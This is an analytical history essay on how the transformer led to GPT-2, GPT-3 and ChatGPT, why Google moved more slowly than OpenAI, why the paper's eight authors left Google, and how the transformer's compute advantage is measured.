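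Some influence may have gone in the other direction. When OpenAI announced the sentiment neuron, a user of fast.ai's forum asked in *Transfer Learning with OpenAI's Unsupervised Sentiment Neuron?* whether one could reuse the model's saved weights for other text tasks. Several people were evidently thinking about reusing language models before anyone had combined them with the transformer.

### GPT-2

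Four months after OpenAI released GPT-1, it was outscored by Google's BERT, which used attention in both directions. OpenAI nevertheless kept the left-to-right design, which can generate text. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, which traces Radford's papers, argues that he and his colleagues first used next-token prediction to learn representations, and realised only gradually, and partly by accident, that models trained this way could do much more.

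GPT-2, from February 2019, was the turning point. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, started from the observation that a system for a single task learns $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, while a general system has to learn

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task}).$$

A user can describe a task in words and put the description in the same sequence as the input. Ordinary web pages contain many tasks in this form. One page in the training data quoted a man who hated the word "perfume" and thought it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" A model that predicts such pages well has to learn a little translation. OpenAI's researchers therefore expected a large enough language model to pick up many tasks without any labelled examples.

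To get varied text of reasonable quality, OpenAI collected about 8 million documents from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with a net approval score of at least three. It trained four sizes of the same design, the smallest equivalent to GPT-1, and tested them without fine-tuning. In one test, LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context.

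| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 35.1 | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 15.6 | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 10.9 | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 8.6 | 17.5 |
| Previous record | 59.2% | 99.8 | 18.3 |

The largest GPT-2 model set records on seven of eight language-modelling data sets, although it had not trained on any of them. The exception was a data set of sentences in random order, where earlier sentences don't help predict later ones. In answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. It was well behind specialised systems on summarization, translation and general question answering.

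The results from the four model sizes were the best evidence so far that a bigger transformer is more capable in general. Radford and colleagues noted that even the largest model could have learned more from its training text. On LAMBADA, however, the gain from each doubling in size shrank from about six percentage points to four, then three. The paper also didn't include an LSTM of comparable size, so its results could not show whether the transformer was necessary.

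OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper but initially released only the smallest model, because it feared that people would use the largest for fake news, spam and impersonation. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it called this an experiment and admitted that others could reproduce the work. It also argued that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so central to AI that nobody could control research on them without slowing the whole field. OpenAI was restricting a trained model whose output it could inspect for possible misuse, whereas a reviewer in 2017 had only the technique to judge.

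Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract attention. Outside that group, he saw mostly amazement and concern. By the time OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, others had released larger ones, as OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) acknowledged. Earlier that year, according to OpenAI's timeline, a programmer named Adam King had put the available versions on TalktoTransformer.com, where members of the public could use them to generate text.

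### GPT-3

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters. Its design was nearly the same as GPT-2's, but its training required about 3,800 times as much compute as GPT-1's. The model was far too big to fit in one GPU's memory. OpenAI split the layers and the individual matrix multiplications across many GPUs in a cluster that Microsoft provided, according to *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview.

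The main discovery was how much GPT-3 could learn from its prompt, the text that a user gives it to continue. A user could write a few examples of a task, add a new case, and let the model complete the pattern, with no change to its parameters. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent with no examples and 86.4 percent with several. Most of GPT-2's mistakes on this test were words that could plausibly continue the passage but could not end it, and the examples help by making it clear that the answer is a single final word.

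Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published scaling laws in January 2020 that predicted larger models would keep improving. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, recorded that the lack of diminishing returns still surprised most observers, including the essay's author. This was three years after the transformer paper, and GPT-1 and GPT-2 were already public.

OpenAI did not let people download GPT-3. From June 2020 it sold access over the internet, at first only to applicants it had approved.

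### ChatGPT and human feedback

A language model such as GPT-3 continues text, and the most likely continuation is often not what a user wants. Given a question, it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. As Sutskever explained in the 2023 interview, pretraining teaches the network about the world but does not specify how it should behave, which requires a second stage of training.

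OpenAI described its method in early 2022, in a paper on a set of models called InstructGPT. People first wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Raters then compared pairs of answers from the model. From their choices OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. If raters preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training reduced

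$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is small when the preferred answer has a much higher score. Finally, reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and reward, adjusted the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For following instructions, human feedback therefore did more than a hundredfold increase in size. It did not replace pretraining, because the small model had learned its language there.

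ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022, combined this kind of training with a free website and a newer model, GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI did not publish. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that the company had to pay about 200 people to test ChatGPT before the launch. GPT-4 had finished training that August, and GPT-3.5 looked so poor by comparison that he could not imagine people wanting it. He saw the release mainly as a way to prepare OpenAI's systems for GPT-4. A study by the bank UBS, cited in the magazine profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?*, estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within nine weeks.

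Brockman did expect GPT-4 to change the world, so his mistake was about demand. It still shows that demand is hard to forecast, even for people who have the finished product. A reviewer in 2017 would have had to foresee both the later models and the public's response to them.

### OpenAI and Google side by side

Google had published two of the ideas behind ChatGPT, the transformer and its decoder-only version. Pretraining with fine-tuning was also public, from Google's work in 2015 and from ELMo and ULMFiT. OpenAI's contributions were to combine these ideas, make the model much larger while keeping it a general text generator, and train it with human feedback for public use.

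| Date | Company | System | Parameters | Purpose | Public access at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google | Transformer | 213 million | Translation | Code |
| January 2018 | Google | Wikipedia generator | – | Writing articles from sources | Paper, with code to follow |
| June 2018 | OpenAI | GPT-1 | 117 million | Language tasks, after fine-tuning | Paper, code and trained model |
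| October 2018 | Google | BERT | 340 million | Classifying text, finding answers | Paper, code and trained models |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | General text generation | Paper and smallest model |
| October 2019 | Google | T5 | 11 billion | Tasks with text in and text out | Paper, code and trained models |
| January 2020 | Google | Meena | 2.6 billion | Conversation | Paper and sample conversations |
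| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 billion | General text generation | Paper, then paid access by application |
| May 2021 | Google | LaMDA | 137 billion | Conversation | Announcement |
| April 2022 | Google | PaLM | 540 billion | General language tasks | Paper |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | not published | Conversation | Free website |
| March 2023 | Google | Bard | not published | Conversation | Public chatbot |

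OpenAI released GPT-1 12 months after the transformer paper and ChatGPT nearly five and a half years after it. Google's models were sometimes larger than OpenAI's. BERT was larger than GPT-1, T5 was larger than GPT-2, and PaLM was three times as large as GPT-3. The companies differed more clearly in what their models were for and who could use them. From 2019 OpenAI concentrated on general text generators and let outsiders use them, while Google released models for specific tasks and kept its conversational ones internal.

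The dates don't explain the pace of development. They record when each company made something public, which may be long after it had a working system, as with GPT-4. During the five years before ChatGPT, chips improved, Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and researchers developed training with human feedback, any of which may have determined the pace. The table also includes no large recurrent model, so it doesn't show how far OpenAI would have got with a bigger version of the LSTM it already had in April 2017.

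## What participants later said about who saw its importance

Release dates show what Google and OpenAI did with the transformer, but not what people there understood about it. The most direct evidence of that is what participants have said since. Nearly all of their statements date from 2023 or later, when ChatGPT had already made the paper famous and most of the speakers had something to gain from a particular version of events.

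| Speaker | Role in June 2017 | When they spoke | Position by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Co-author, Google | 2024 | Head of Inceptive, a biotech start-up that uses transformers |
| Ashish Vaswani | Co-author, Google | 2024 | Co-founder of the start-up Essential AI |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Co-author, Google | 2024 | Researcher at OpenAI |
| Illia Polosukhin | Co-author, had just left Google | 2023 | Co-founder of the blockchain company Near |
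| Mat Kelcey | Engineer, Google | 2024 | No obvious stake |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google | 2023 to 2026 | Same post |
| Sergey Brin | President of Alphabet, Google's parent company | December 2025 | Board member, working on Google's Gemini models |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, OpenAI | 2023 | Its chief scientist |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder, OpenAI | 2023 | Its chief executive |

A founder raising money benefits from a reputation for foresight. Pichai has reason to present a delay as prudent, while Altman has reason to say Google failed to see the paper's importance. Kelcey's and Brin's remarks are easier to believe because both men admitted mistakes.

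Some of the speakers' smaller errors are easy to check. In a podcast interview of April 2026, covered in PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI search latency and Google's 180bn bet*, Pichai placed ChatGPT's launch in the week of Thanksgiving, but it came the week after. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a recorded talk to students, Brin credited the transformer to Noam Shazeer alone, although the paper lists eight equal contributors and credits Uszkoreit with proposing the central idea. These errors are minor, but people who misremember dates and credit can also misremember a vague hunch as a clear prediction. Documents from 2017 would help check their recollections, but very few are public.

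### Believers and doubters at Google

In early 2024, Uszkoreit said it had been clear to the team that transformers could do "magical things". He thought Google had recognized what it had but failed to act on it, and that it could probably have had a model like GPT-3, or even GPT-3.5, in 2019 or 2020.

The hardware part of this claim holds up. Google trained its Meena chatbot, announced in January 2020, for 30 days on a machine capable of about $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second. At full speed that comes to roughly $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, close to the $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Real training runs reach only part of full speed, so training a GPT-3 on the same machine might have taken a few months, and Google surely had the resources for that. GPT-3.5 in 2019 is much less plausible. OpenAI took two more years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, during which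 it also worked out how to train such models with human feedback.

Uszkoreit was more modest about what the team had understood in another interview that November. He said they had seen "pretty staggering" behaviour around the time of the paper, but he didn't think they had expected it to lead to products like ChatGPT. He partly blamed Google's caution about products, but said the researchers had not been all that confident either.

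Vaswani remembers a hunch that the team was onto "something more general". One night before the deadline, he told Aidan Gomez in the office that the work would go beyond translation and that speech, audio and vision should share one architecture. Two documents from the time support his account. One is a design document that he, Uszkoreit and Polosukhin wrote before the paper existed, called "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks". The other is the paper's passage on future work, which Uszkoreit says the team obsessed over because they knew the work might be a big deal. Both are evidence of a hunch about many kinds of data, but not of a forecast of what larger language models would do.

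Shazeer seems to have come closest to that idea. According to Kaiser, around the time of the paper Shazeer proposed to Google's executives that the company abandon its search index and train a huge transformer instead. Kaiser thought this was ridiculous. No public document confirms the proposal, but the story makes Kaiser look short-sighted, and people seldom invent stories like that. It also fits Shazeer's interview in The Batch's *AI Transformed*, where he called next-word prediction the perfect research problem because it is simple to define, has a huge amount of training data, and is "AI-complete", meaning that fully solving it would require solving the rest of AI. If Kaiser remembers correctly, he and Shazeer strongly disagreed about what the same results justified.

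Shazeer thought large language models could have been built without the transformer. On a panel that NVIDIA hosted in 2024, he compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion. He said the industrial revolution could have run on steam, but it would have been "a pain". He apparently believed in large language models whatever their architecture, and the transformer made them practical.

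Other people close to the project doubted that it would work. Llion Jones described it to Kelcey, who was unconvinced and now calls this "the biggest incorrect prediction of my life". Uszkoreit's father Hans, a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical about throwing out recurrent networks. In 2016 Uszkoreit and several colleagues had published a paper on self-attention, tested only on very short texts. None of the colleagues wanted to take it further, because they were busy applying what they already had to Search and other products. They decided this before the strong translation results of spring 2017, so their decision is weak evidence of how people judged the finished paper. But it does show that specialists who had worked with self-attention did not see where it would lead.

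Google's management seems to have taken little interest. Several of the authors recall that their bosses hardly ever asked them for updates. Brin supported this account when he told the Stanford students that Google had "underinvested" after publishing the paper, had not taken it all that seriously, and had not necessarily put money into scaling up computing power. As president of Alphabet in 2017, he was in a good position to know what senior management thought. But he was speaking in December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 was outperforming its rivals, which made the mistake easier to admit. He also credited the company's recovery to its long investment in research, chips and data centres.

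### OpenAI's story and its old emails

In Sutskever and Altman's simpler account, OpenAI saw the transformer's importance at once and Google missed it. Sutskever said in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, a March 2023 interview, that he and his colleagues recognised it immediately and went on to train GPT-1. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How Google gave the key breakthrough technology for ChatGPT to OpenAI* (2023) quotes him telling *The Atlantic* that the day after the paper appeared, they thought "That is the thing", because it gave them everything they wanted. Altman told a journalist the same year that he didn't think "anyone at Google realized what it meant". He had no direct view of discussions inside Google, and his statement is too broad if Shazeer did propose replacing the search index.

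Readers can compare Sutskever's memory with what he wrote in 2017 because OpenAI (2024) published a selection of old emails. It did so in its defence after Elon Musk, who co-founded and helped to fund the organisation, sued it.

On 12 June 2017, the day the transformer paper went online, Sutskever sent Musk a progress report. The report shows OpenAI's priorities, though he could hardly have discussed the paper so soon. He wrote about a robot hand, a program that played the video game Dota 2, and self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with one another. He called self-play "a key path" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence.

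A month later, Sutskever sent Musk a long email about what building AGI would require. He wanted to increase OpenAI's GPUs from 600 to 5,000, and he argued that neural networks would become much faster because they suit the new parallel hardware. He also listed missing ideas, such as how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another. He expected researchers to find the right algorithm by experimenting with competing agents in a simulation, and he predicted convincing chatbots within three years. He mentioned recent large experiments by Google and Facebook with image-recognition networks and similar systems, but the published text of the email never mentions the transformer, although parallel training was its main selling point.

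Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk on 31 January 2018 that OpenAI had a "credible path" in self-play. He also listed the eight breakthroughs of the previous five years that he considered most popular with researchers. Two were in machine translation, including Sutskever's work at Google. The transformer was not on the list. OpenAI released GPT-1 less than five months later. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI was making "fast progress on language" and that he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot within a year. He mentioned this after news about Dota and robot hands. OpenAI announced GPT-2 two months later.

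The emails don't disprove Sutskever's account. OpenAI chose which ones to publish and blacked out parts of them. Its leaders were also writing to a funder who cared about hardware and about beating Google, so they may have seen no reason to mention an early experiment with text. Alec Radford did begin working with the transformer in 2017, which fits Sutskever's account well. Sutskever also said in 2023 that OpenAI had started with two big ideas, learning from unlabelled data and reinforcement learning, and that its first really big project was Dota. Most likely, OpenAI placed its largest bet on something else, while Sutskever soon saw the transformer as the right network for its existing research on next-token prediction, which is impressive but far short of foreseeing ChatGPT.

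The case went to trial in April 2026. Most of the exhibits concern control and money, but one bears on who expected to profit from published research. Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 about the danger of doing research in the open. He argued that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale. OpenAI was itself building on an idea from Google at the time.

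### Why Google moved more slowly

Pichai has suggested that Google was content to let others go first. In 2023 he said it wasn't clear that launching first would have worked out as well for Google, which could do more once people had seen how the technology worked. In Bloomberg News' *Google's Sundar Pichai Lays Out His AI Roadmap* (2024), he pointed out that Google had not been first in search or email either.

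This explanation fits badly with what happened. ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT* reports that Google was in "code red" in December 2022, with Pichai moving departments onto AI. A company that had planned to follow would not have needed an emergency response. The same article reports a claim by Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google before he became head of AI at Microsoft, that Google nearly launched its own chatbot before OpenAI did. Pichai has since given another reason. According to Business Chief's *What Does Google CEO Sundar Pichai Really Think of OpenAI?*, he said on stage at a conference in October 2025 that Google's chatbot had not been good enough yet, and he gave OpenAI credit for releasing its own first. No statement from before ChatGPT points to a policy of waiting, so the claim that Google planned to follow looks like a later justification.

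Former employees more often blame bureaucracy. *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (Advisor Perspectives, 2023) cites several who said that ideas needed approval from multiple layers of management, and that researchers at Google Brain, one of the company's main AI groups, lacked a clear strategy and worried about their visibility on papers. Polosukhin said that Google doesn't act on an idea unless it is "a billion-dollar business". But he left before the paper came out, so he could not have seen from the inside how managers handled the transformer afterwards.

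Google quickly released the transformer's code, BERT and, after ChatGPT, Bard, so approval can't have been slow for everything. The layers of management probably delayed new products, but mainly those that no senior executive was pushing.

Gomez and Pichai both exaggerate how Google used the transformer in existing products. Google applied it to Search through BERT 28 months after the paper came out. Gomez, who now runs Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, was therefore wrong when he told the *Financial Times* that Google wasn't adopting the technology. Pichai said in the 2026 podcast that the transformer came out of work on product problems such as translation and speech recognition. He overstated Google's speed when he added that it had applied the design to Search straight away.

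The cost and speed of serving answers explain part of this delay. Polosukhin, who worked on question answering in Search in 2016, recalls that a system had to respond within milliseconds and cost very little to run. PPC Land reports that Search teams now have time budgets of 10 to 30 milliseconds, and that a team that saves three milliseconds may use half of that time for new features. At 20 milliseconds per token, a transformer would take two seconds to write a 100-token answer. Even BERT, which only ranked pages, strained Google's usual hardware.

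Cost is a poor explanation for why Google had no separate chatbot, though. A small trial would not have had to meet Search's time limits. OpenAI had far less money and still released GPT-3 with restricted access in 2020, and Google could have done something similar.

None of the participants quoted here has said that Google held back a chatbot to protect its search advertising, though this is another common theory. Shazeer had apparently warned of the threat. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that well before ChatGPT he predicted that chatbots might replace search and create trillions of dollars in value. Digital Trends, drawing on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, described a fear about advertising in early 2023, but by then the worry was that Microsoft would take the business.

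A threat to search could also have made Google move faster. When Apple launched its voice assistant Siri, Google's leaders worried that it would take search traffic, and they gave much more attention to Uszkoreit's group, which worked on answering questions directly. Uszkoreit later called this "a false panic". Protecting advertising is a plausible motive, but there is little evidence for it.

There is much better support for the explanation that Google feared embarrassment. Brin said Google was "too scared" to release its chatbots because they say dumb things. Pichai said the version of LaMDA he saw internally was "a lot more toxic", and that Google had a higher bar for quality, perhaps because of its long experience of measuring Search. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presents this as a deliberate choice over safety.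 Shazeer's side of the story is similar, since according to Huxiu, Google refused to release Meena because of safety risks. These people have different interests, and Brin and Pichai disagree about whether the caution was a mistake, but they agree that Google was cautious.

The best evidence for this explanation is Google's announcement of Meena rather than anyone's later recollection. In it, Google cited safety and bias, almost three years before ChatGPT could have influenced its account. The company accepted more risk after OpenAI went first. By then, people expected chatbots to make mistakes, and staying out of the market had also become risky.

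But caution cannot explain the years from 2017 to 2019, when Google had not yet announced a chatbot that it might have held back. Brin's other admission, that Google did not take the transformer seriously enough, explains that period more convincingly. It fits what the authors remembered, that managers rarely asked about the project, and the fact that nobody took up Shazeer's proposal. It fits less well after that, because Google used an amount of computing power not far from GPT-3's on a single chatbot, Meena.

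## When and why the eight authors left Google

All eight authors have left Google. A Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished in July 2023, as the last of them was leaving, concluded that they "didn't see a long-term future at Google". But six of them stayed for about four years or longer after the paper appeared, and only Shazeer's exit is clearly linked to a dispute over a product.

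| Author | Role in the paper | Left Google | Went to | Reported reason | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Built the first models with Vaswani | February 2017 | Near | To start a company | Near, co-founder (March 2024) |
| Aidan Gomez | Wrote the Tensor2Tensor code with Kaiser | September 2019 | Cohere | To start a company | Cohere, chief executive (April 2026) |
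| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention | Mid-2021 | Inceptive | To start a company | Inceptive, chief executive (March 2024) |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Wrote the Tensor2Tensor code with Gomez | Mid-2021 | OpenAI | – | OpenAI, researcher (October 2025), may have left since |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposed the scaled, multi-head form of attention | October 2021 | Character.AI | Google would not release his chatbot | OpenAI, head of architecture research (June 2026) |
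| Ashish Vaswani | Built the first models with Polosukhin | Late 2021 | Adept | To start a company | Nvidia (June 2026) |
| Niki Parmar | Built, tuned and tested many versions of the model | Late 2021 | Adept | To start a company | Anthropic, researcher (mid-2026) |
| Llion Jones | Wrote the first codebase, worked on fast inference and visualisations | July 2023 | Sakana AI | To start a company | Sakana AI, chief technology officer (October 2025) |

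The roles come from the paper's note on contributions, where Vaswani and colleagues also wrote that the order of names is random. Shazeer had been surprised to find his name first in an early draft. The order of names doesn't support the Bloomberg column's description of Vaswani as the lead author, although the note credits him with a crucial part in every aspect of the work.

### Seven of the eight exits

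Polosukhin left Google before the strong translation results of spring 2017, so he can't have left because of how Google treated the paper. He founded Near, now known for its blockchain, the same month the paper came out.

Gomez was an undergraduate at the University of Toronto when Kaiser took him on as an intern, and he learned only months later that the internships were meant for doctoral students. He left Google Brain for good in September 2019, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and co-founded Cohere. He was still running Cohere in April 2026, when the company announced a partnership with the German start-up Aleph Alpha. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Aleph Alpha's main shareholders promised $600 million in financing as part of the deal.

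Five authors left within a few months of each other in 2021. Uszkoreit's company, Inceptive, uses neural networks to design mRNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins. Kaiser is the only one of the eight who has not founded a company. OpenAI still listed him as a researcher in the notes to his 2025 talk, *Learning Powerful Models*. The undated notes to a podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, describe him as a former researcher there. That suggests he has since left, but a podcast description is weak evidence.

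Vaswani and Parmar left Google together to co-found Adept, which worked on AI agents for office tasks. Both had left Adept by early 2023, before Amazon hired most of its team, and then founded Essential AI. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic had recently hired Parmar. Stackforce's *Niki Parmar*, a profile on a site that compiles work histories, dates her start there to January 2025 and in mid-2026 still listed her as leading reinforcement learning research at Anthropic.

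Vaswani stayed with Essential AI until June 2026, when Nvidia hired its team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Goldman reports in *Nvidia acquires Essential AI team including Transformer coauthor Ashish Vaswani* that he was to work on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. Nvidia hired the team partly to take it away from AMD, a rival chipmaker that had invested in Essential AI and whose GPUs the start-up relied on.

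Jones was the last of the eight to leave Google. When he confirmed in July 2023 that he was leaving, he told a Bloomberg columnist that he had only recently begun to feel famous. He co-founded Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo.

### Shazeer, Meena and Character.AI

Shazeer joined Google in 2000, left in 2009 and came back in 2012 to work on neural networks at Google Brain, according to Huxiu. After the transformer paper he worked on the Meena chatbot, which he and his colleague Daniel De Freitas wanted to release. Google decided against it, and in 2021 the two men left and founded Character.AI, according to NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*. Character.AI let anyone talk to chatbots that played invented or famous characters. It became one of the most popular services of its kind, and by April 2023 it had raised nearly $200 million with only about 20 employees.

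In August 2024 Google brought Shazeer back, along with part of his team. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology (Quartz, 2026). Google did not buy the company. NDTV puts Shazeer's stake at 30 to 40 percent and his payout at between $750 million and $1 billion, which is roughly that share of $2.7 billion.

Google let Shazeer leave in 2021 rather than release a chatbot. In 2024 it paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back. He became a vice president of engineering and one of the leaders of its work on Gemini, the models behind its own chatbot. The price is good evidence of how much Google valued him after ChatGPT's release, but not of what it thought of the transformer in 2017.

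Shazeer stayed for less than two years. On 17 June 2026 OpenAI told its staff that he was joining, and he confirmed it publicly. The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* presented his exit as a sign that even enormous payments cannot keep such people for long. Sam Altman said he had waited ten years to work with Shazeer. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, named him head of architecture research, according to Huxiu. His job is to find new designs and develop the transformer further, according to 龙's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父*, a Chinese report that draws on the American news site The Information.

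Character.AI did badly after its founders left. According to 龙's report, early in 2026 it agreed to settle several lawsuits in which families linked its chatbots to teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. In October it announced bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

The lawsuits show that a chatbot open to everyone can bring serious legal trouble, and a company of Google's size would have made an attractive defendant. But they do not prove that Google was right to hold Meena back. In 2020, Google had cited general concerns about safety and bias. The lawsuits concerned minors who formed close relationships with artificial characters, and Character.AI had designed its product for long personal conversations. A Google chatbot built for answering questions might have caused less harm of that kind, or Google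 might have made the same mistakes with many more users.

### What the departures can show

The authors who were still at Google in 2018 and 2019 kept working with the transformer design. Shazeer and Kaiser helped build the Wikipedia generator, and Jones and Parmar worked on the hybrids of transformers and recurrent networks. If Google's indifference to the paper had driven the authors out, they would probably have left during those years.

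The obvious comparison would be the rate at which other senior AI researchers left Google in the same years, but Google does not publish one. The nearest figure in the Bloomberg column is an estimate that 7,133 people at Google worked on AI in 2023, which is a count of staff and says nothing about how many had gone. Without a rate, one can still ask what rate would make the authors' behaviour unsurprising. Leave out Polosukhin, who had already gone, and Gomez, who was an intern. Suppose each of the other six had the same chance $r$ of leaving in any year, independently of the rest. Then

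$$P(\text{none gone after 4 years}) = (1-r)^{24}, \qquad P(\text{all gone after 6 years}) = \big(1-(1-r)^6\big)^6.$$

The 24 in the first formula is six people times four years.

| Yearly chance of leaving | None of the six gone by mid-2021 | All six gone by mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 16% |
| 30% | 0.02% | 47% |

No single turnover rate makes it likely both that all six would still be at Google after four years and that all six would be gone two years later. A low rate makes the departures very unlikely, and a high rate makes it very unlikely that all six would have stayed for the first four years. This reasoning is crude because Vaswani and Parmar clearly did not decide independently, and friends leaving together can be enough to create a cluster of departures. Still, the pattern looks much more like the result of a change in 2021 than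 a slow reaction to the 2017 paper.

By then, OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 what a very large transformer could do, and Google had two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, that it would not release. Investment in start-ups reached a record in 2021, so a well-known researcher could raise money on reputation alone. By April 2023, Adept had raised $415 million with about 40 employees. In July 2023 the Bloomberg column put the combined value of the authors' companies at about $4.1 billion.

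We can't separate these causes by date, so we have to look at individual cases. Shazeer's is the best evidence for frustration over products, because his dispute with Google was about a particular chatbot and he went on to build one. Gomez and Polosukhin have both complained about how slowly Google turned research into products, but they left before Google announced Meena. Uszkoreit's case is evidence against this explanation, because someone frustrated by the lack of a Google chatbot would be unlikely to turn to designing mRNA. For Vaswani and Parmar, money and independence explain the move about as well as frustration does.

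Google has also lost senior people who had no part in the transformer paper, for reasons that have little to do with how it was received. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, announced his move to Anthropic two days after Shazeer announced his. In August 2026 Jeff Dean left after 27 years to start a company with three colleagues, and Demis Hassabis stepped down as leader of Google DeepMind. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quoted Peter J. Liu, the former Google researcher who had led the Wikipedia project, as expecting more people to follow. According to Fortune (2026), Dean left because a team outside a public company can make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Axios, in its June article, wrote that top researchers also weigh access to computing power and whether a laboratory's leaders will use their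 power responsibly, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could offer shares ahead of their expected stock market listings.

The timing of the exits is modest evidence that in 2017 the six had more of a hunch about a promising design than a confident forecast. Someone certain that the transformer would soon be worth billions had a strong reason to leave at once and raise money for it, and none of them did. They may also have stayed because they needed Google's computers, or because they thought they could persuade the company from inside, as Shazeer reportedly tried to do with his proposal to replace the search index.

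### Jones on the field's concentration

Several of the authors now want to see the transformer replaced. Jones has been the bluntest. At the TED AI conference in San Francisco in October 2025, VentureBeat reported, he said that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers and would sharply reduce his own work on them. He argued that more money and talent had made AI research narrower, because investors want returns and researchers fear that a rival will publish first, so both prefer safe variations on a design that already works. He compared this to the years before 2017, when researchers were making small improvements to recurrent networks that the transformer would soon make largely pointless.

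Jones also said that the transformer came out of conversations over lunch and at whiteboards, with no pressure from management. The authors recalled that their bosses hardly ever asked for updates. This lack of interest later slowed Google's products, but it may have given the group room to try something that, as Jones told the Bloomberg columnist, "sounded mad".

Sakana AI promotes itself as a place for unusual research, so Jones has a commercial reason to call everyone else's work too narrow. But Gomez, whose company sells transformer models, also said on NVIDIA's 2024 panel that the world needs something better. Kaiser's podcast interview was largely about whether transformers can generalise as people do and whether another design will replace them, although he also credits AI coding tools with making his research ten times as productive. OpenAI, whose products are built on the transformer,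 has hired one of the transformer's inventors partly to look for new designs.

If Jones is right about the incentives, transformers dominate partly because people have put so much effort into them. Thousands of researchers have spent years tuning transformers, and chipmakers have adapted their hardware to them, while recurrent networks have had far less tuning and hardware support. Comparing a well-tuned transformer with a neglected rival would then overstate how much the original idea contributed.

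## Later measurements of how much the transformer contributed

Since 2020, several groups have tried to measure the transformer's advantage over the networks it replaced, with estimates ranging from about seven times to several hundred times. The estimates differ mostly because the groups compared it with different networks and assumed different amounts of compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If an LSTM needs $10^{18}$ FLOP of training to predict text as well as a transformer trained with $10^{17}$, the transformer's gain is 10.

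As with data, a small difference in error corresponds to a large multiple of compute. On the curve Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, which has an exponent of 0.05, a design that lowers error by 5 percent gives the same improvement as using 2.8 times the compute.

The gain can also change with scale. Text is partly unpredictable, so some error would remain even for a perfect model. Subtract that irreducible part, and suppose that the rest follows $A\,C^{-a}$ for the old method and $B\,C^{-b}$ for the new one. An old-style model trained with compute $C$ then does as well as a new-style model trained with $C/f(C)$, where

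$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}.$$

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same for small and large models. If the new method has the larger exponent, a test on small models will understate the gain for large ones.

Compute-equivalent gain counts arithmetic and ignores time, so it leaves out the time that the transformer saves by keeping GPUs busy.

### The first scaling curves with LSTMs

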